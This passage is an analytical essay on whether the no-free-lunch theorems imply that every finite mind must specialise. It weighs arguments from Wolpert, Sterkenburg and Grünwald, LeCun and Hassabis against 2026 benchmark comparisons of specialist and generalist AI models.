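Some functions are easy to describe but hard to search. A needle-in-a-haystack function has the value 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. With a million inputs, a short program plus about 20 bits for the needle's position describes it, while a typical function with values of 0 and 1 needs about a million bits. The universal prior therefore gives needle functions a share of the probability that does not shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. If every position is equally likely, any searcher must check about half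 the inputs on average to find the needle. Suppose such functions account for a thousandth of the probability and there are a billion inputs. The searcher then needs at least 500,000 evaluations on average across all functions, even if it solves every other problem immediately.

A predictor can do well on the same functions by guessing 0 everywhere, which is wrong at only one point, but a searcher's score depends entirely on finding that point.

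Everitt and colleagues warn against overinterpreting their result, because the growth they prove could be extremely slow. For an algorithm with a 100-bit description, one of their proofs guarantees only about 2^(−100) evaluations per input. With a billion inputs, that is far less than one evaluation, so algorithms could still differ greatly in practice.

Their result also covers only black-box search. A chemist looking for a drug knows the structure of each molecule and can reject most candidates before any trial. Such knowledge comes largely from prediction, where a preference for simplicity helps more. An agent can also often choose an easier problem. In Arbital's example, finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is extremely hard in general, but organisms can use proteins that fold reliably into some other shape.

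Some needle-in-a-haystack problems remain infeasible. An agent that must guess a randomly chosen 128-bit key, and learns only whether each guess is right, needs about 2^127 guesses on average, however intelligent it is. To do better, it would have to get information another way, such as by finding out where the owner stored the key.

### Whether structure is only an assumption

*The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert 2021) argues that the appeal to structure is incomplete, because knowing only that the world is not uniform gives us no reason to prefer one learning method over another. If method A beats method B under some priors, B beats A by a corresponding amount under others, so a uniform average over all priors yields another no-free-lunch theorem. For example, runs of heads might usually continue in one non-uniform world and usually end in another,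 so opposite bets would be better in the two worlds. Wolpert uses the uniform prior as a mathematical tool for finding out what a method must assume, and does not claim that the real world is uniform.

He also criticises the prior behind Laplace's rule, which treats every frequency of heads as equally likely. Statistical physics instead treats every detailed arrangement of a system's parts as equally likely, and it successfully predicts the behaviour of magnets and other systems. So parts of the world do resemble the fair coin. This barely weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because Laplace's rule loses only about 3 bits on 100 flips of such a coin, and the argument only needs patterns to be common.

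Wolpert is right that the reply needs a more specific assumption, namely that the world tends to have the kinds of pattern our learners prefer. The obvious evidence is that these learners have worked so far, but inferring that they will keep working assumes that patterns continue. This is the problem of induction, which the philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Logic cannot guarantee that patterns will continue, because there is no contradiction in supposing that they stop, and appealing to experience is circular.

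Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reply that Wolpert's average needs a justification too. Weighting all labelings equally assumes that learning is impossible, and weighting all priors equally makes the same assumption at the level of priors. They still accept the weaker conclusion that every algorithm given only data fails in some situation where another succeeds. This holds even in worlds that a computer could generate. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that for every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it predicts badly and another algorithm predicts perfectly. So assuming that the world is computable does not identify a best practical learner.

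Sterkenburg and Grünwald also deny that induction rests on a single assumption about nature. Every inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that all inferences need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother. They argue that many standard algorithms take both data and a model, such as a set of candidate rules, as inputs. Learning theory can then show that choosing the rule with the fewest training errors makes sense relative to that set, while choosing the one with the most errors does not. The user still has to defend the model, which will require further assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this leaves Hume's problem unsolved, but they think it matches how scientists justify their inferences.

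Hume's problem of induction applies to Chollet as much as to his critics. His evidence, from octopuses to the history of physics, supports a forecast only if past patterns continue, so both sides assume a world that minds can learn about. They can still disagree about how much structure different fields share, and so about how much of what a single system learns in one field it could use in another.

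## The narrower claim that every finite mind must specialise

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, denies that general intelligence exists but still expects superhuman machines. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He objects to the word "general" because, he argues, evolution fitted humans to the tasks that helped them survive, which is why a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. He prefers "artificial super intelligence" because it assumes nothing about the human mind.

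LeCun's view is therefore no objection to superintelligence as such. But he supports it with the no-free-lunch theorems, which he takes to mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. This is correct if all labelings are equally likely. Under that assumption, a learner answering 1,000 yes-or-no questions outside its training data gets half right on average, and it gets 600 or more right on only about one labeling in seven billion. The calculation leaves open whether the tasks people care about fall within that small fraction.

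### The shuffled optic nerve

LeCun described a thought experiment in a 2019 interview on the AI Podcast (*Yann LeCun*). In it, someone cuts an infant's optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and inserts a device that reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. Every signal still reaches the brain, but in a different place. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Signals from points close together in the world would reach distant parts of the visual cortex, where neurons connect mostly to their neighbours and so could not compare them. The cortex has an inductive bias towards patterns among neighbouring points, meaning a built-in preference for those patterns over others that fit the same data.

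The prediction is plausible, but it concerns the wiring of one organ. A computer can compare any two fibres, wherever they arrive. Fibres from neighbouring points usually carry similar signals, so a program could search the roughly 500 billion possible pairs for similar ones and reconstruct most of the original layout. Specifying one ordering of a million fibres takes about 18.5 million bits, or a little over two megabytes. A learner without the cortex's bias would have to acquire that information once, and could then process images in the usual way.

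Such a program would still have an inductive bias, because it assumes that similar signals come from neighbouring points. It would fail if the device reshuffled the fibres at every moment, or under the kind of shuffle in the no-free-lunch theorem, which reassigns the correct answers among whole images, so that two nearly identical photographs of a cat could have opposite labels. The thought experiment shows that human vision is specialised, but a finite mind could be far less so.

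### Counting the functions a brain can represent

LeCun also argues from a count of possible functions. If each of the million fibres is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different images. A visual test, such as whether an image contains a cat, answers yes or no for each image, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tests. In a December 2025 post, LeCun put the brain's capacity at no more than 3.2 × 10^15 bits, allowing 32 bits for each of 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain could therefore represent at most 2^(3.2×10^15) tests. The exponent for the brain has 16 digits and the exponent for all possible tests has 301,030, so the fraction of tests a brain could represent is practically zero.

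The arithmetic is right, but it gives every function equal weight, as the original theorem does. Nearly all of these functions assign their answers in no discernible pattern, and the shortest description of such a function is about as long as the full table of its answers, so nobody could even state the problem. People can specify far fewer functions. For example, fewer than 2^8,000,000 programs are shorter than a megabyte, and LeCun's limit is large enough to cover every function they compute. It would even cover every function computed by a program shorter than 400 terabytes. A real brain surely can't represent all of those, since LeCun's figure is only an upper limit, but the count does not rule out any particular useful function.

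By this count, chimpanzees, humans and any possible superintelligence are about equally specialised. Even a computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could represent at most 2^(10^80) functions, which is also a negligible share of the total.

In the 2019 interview, LeCun anticipated the reply that the missing functions don't matter. He said we think we are general because we cannot imagine tasks outside our comprehension. His example was a gas, whose pressure and temperature we can measure, though these amount to very few bits compared with the position and momentum of every molecule. He thinks the molecules' motion could contain strong structure that humans cannot perceive. A differently built mind might be able to use any such structure, which is a reason to expect that machines could surpass us. If there is none, no mind can predict the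 motion better than chance, so our failure to do so is not a sign of specialisation.

### General and universal intelligence

In December 2025, LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Universal intelligence means competence across all computable environments. General intelligence requires only competence, or the ability to acquire it, across a very wide range of real-world problems.

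Hassabis granted that any practical, finite system needs some specialisation around the kind of data it is learning. But he argued that brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. In theory, he wrote, such a system can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data.

This claim is too strong if "learn" means "work out from data". Putnam showed that every computable predictor does badly on some computable sequence, however much time and memory the predictor has. A system that can run any program still needs some way to find the right one. Hassabis's claim is easier to defend if it is about what such an architecture could compute if someone supplied the program.

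LeCun answered that real minds have bounded resources, and that the disagreement was "largely one of vocabulary". The argument about chess suggests he was right about that. LeCun said humans "suck" at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore enough lines of play. Hassabis found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. LeCun was talking about how well humans play, whereas Hassabis meant the range of things they can do. Someone who can play a hundred games, each worse than the best program for that game, is a mediocre generalist rather than a specialist.

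Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, treat general intelligence as a matter of degree and define it roughly as using information to reach many different goals in many different settings. No finite being could achieve every goal everywhere. Human plans, for example, would fail at the centre of a star. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that any way of combining so many goals and environments into a single score would be arbitrary. LeCun's count is one such way. It weights every function equally, but hardly anyone would choose those weights to compare two engineers or two AI systems.

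### Which arguments for specialisation follow from the theorem

LeCun and three colleagues developed his position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They reject several well-known definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), most of them for inconsistency, because a definition that covers only human tasks, or only economically valuable ones, isn't really general. This objection is about wording and doesn't depend on any theorem.

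Goldfeder and colleagues do use the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions that cover "literally anything computable", which they consider impossible to satisfy. As with Chollet's argument, though, the theorem doesn't rule out competence over a wide range. One definition they call infeasible, from Morris and colleagues, requires only performance at or above human level on "a wide range of tasks". Another, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and includes every computable environment. But their formula weights each environment by 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complex ones, so the theorem's equal weighting doesn't apply and some agents score higher than others. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that no finite agent could do well in all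 the environments, but the formula can rank agents without requiring that.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that spends a fixed amount of energy on a few tasks will do better at them than one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, since the share for each task then approaches zero. They present this as another way to put the no-free-lunch theorem, but it is a separate argument, because the theorem is stated in terms of evaluations or training examples, not energy.

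The energy argument also assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are a hundred tasks, and each needs 10 units of training in skills common to all of them and 1 unit specific to that task. A hundred specialists would need 1,100 units, and a generalist would need 110. If the tasks had nothing in common, the generalist would save nothing. How much tasks have in common is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

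They also argue that tasks can interfere with each other in training, because they compete for a model's capacity or pull its parameters in different directions. This doesn't follow from the theorem either, but it does occur in experiments. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) describes models trained with reinforcement learning on chat and mathematics, one after the other. A model that learned mathematics first ended up 9.6 points worse at chat than one trained on chat alone. When chat came first, the loss in mathematics was only 1.3 points.

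Training on several subjects together can have a net benefit. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model trained only on mathematics with one trained on several domains, using 30 competition problems with 64 attempts at each. The broader training improved results on 16 problems, worsened them on 11 and made no difference on three. The effect of training on other tasks also depends on the base model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training Qwen3 and Gemma-3 on the same mathematical data changed their performance in opposite directions on many other tasks. Interference therefore looks like an engineering problem that varies in size rather than a fixed penalty for breadth.

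Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry won't match a protein specialist at folding proteins unless it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each query to a dedicated part of the model. Many large models already work this way. If specialised parts inside one system are enough, the need to specialise does little to limit what the whole system can do.

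Goldfeder and colleagues propose a very ambitious goal of their own for the field, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, and they leave open what counts as useful. Unlike a superintelligence, the system only needs to be able to learn each task, and it might have to give up one skill to acquire another. But operators could train copies of it for different tasks, and together the copies would outperform people at everything people do. By limiting the goal to human tasks and useful ones, Goldfeder and colleagues avoid the theorem in the same way as the writers on AI risk who reply to Chollet.

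### Specialist and generalist systems in practice

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and owes its accuracy to an architecture and training designed for that task. LeCun likewise told Manyika that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", though he mentioned a hope for more generic ones. AlphaFold is good evidence that focusing on one problem can improve performance. It is weaker evidence of a limit on general systems, because a general-purpose agent can run AlphaFold as a tool, as biologists do.

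General-purpose models also did well in 2026 on tests of learning something new. LeCun has argued that real intelligence appears when someone solves new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this by placing a system in unfamiliar puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard test setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own setup, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

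The two setups differ mainly in memory. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setup that also retains the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it grows too long. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, about 30 points more than with the standard one. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the best purpose-built entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56 percent. So the generalist was far ahead of the specialist with the adapted setup and slightly behind with the standard one. The comparison is rough, because competition entries have to run offline. The benchmark is also limited to two-dimensional games, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model can learn everything.

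The same models are strong in very different fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on Tier 4 of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, and beat the video game Pokémon FireRed. It would be odd to call a system with that range narrowly specialised, even though it can represent almost none of LeCun's 2^(2^1,000,000) functions.

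These models still perform unevenly across fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's capabilities index but 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

The research group Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026, the two leading models scored 65 percent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick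 out the key findings. These results count against the claim that today's models can already replace people in every kind of work. They are not evidence for specialisation, though, because the models fell short of employees who handle varied work themselves, not of specialist AI systems.

Direct comparisons between specialist and generalist language models have given mixed results. In materials science, *FrontierMat* (2026) reports that extra training in the field raised a fairly small open model's score from 36.7 to 55.4 percent, statistically indistinguishable from GPT-6 Astra's 53.7. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter specialist that beat the far larger Gemini 3.1 Pro by an average of 4.8 points on neuroscience questions. The lead grew from 3.8 points on questions that required three linked facts to 5.8 on those that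 required five. But Gemini had no special training in neuroscience, and according to the paper, similar training would probably improve a frontier model too.

Other specialists did worse than generalists. On the scientific reasoning test in *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3 percent and four science-specialised models averaged 25.0 percent. Those models differ in many ways besides specialisation, but *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The version with extra medical training did worse on both tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms.

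A generalist can also lose performance because it has to be ready for any kind of task. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compares models' scores in a general setting that spans several domains with their scores in setups made for one domain. Most scored 10 to 30 percent lower in the general setting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than 60 percent of its score on reasoning. This is probably the best evidence here for LeCun's side, because the same models were tested in both conditions, though all of them are now several generations old.

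Specialised training may matter less as general models absorb more of each field. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) argues this about models that classify texts on political conflict. When researchers built a specialist model for that field, the general model available was BERT, which had learned from about 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its successor, ModernBERT, learned from 2 trillion, including a great deal about conflict. The paper recommends adapting the latest general model to each task instead of building a new specialist from scratch. LeCun told Manyika that he hopes science will have a similar generic model, which would learn from many sources and then need only a little data from a particular experiment.
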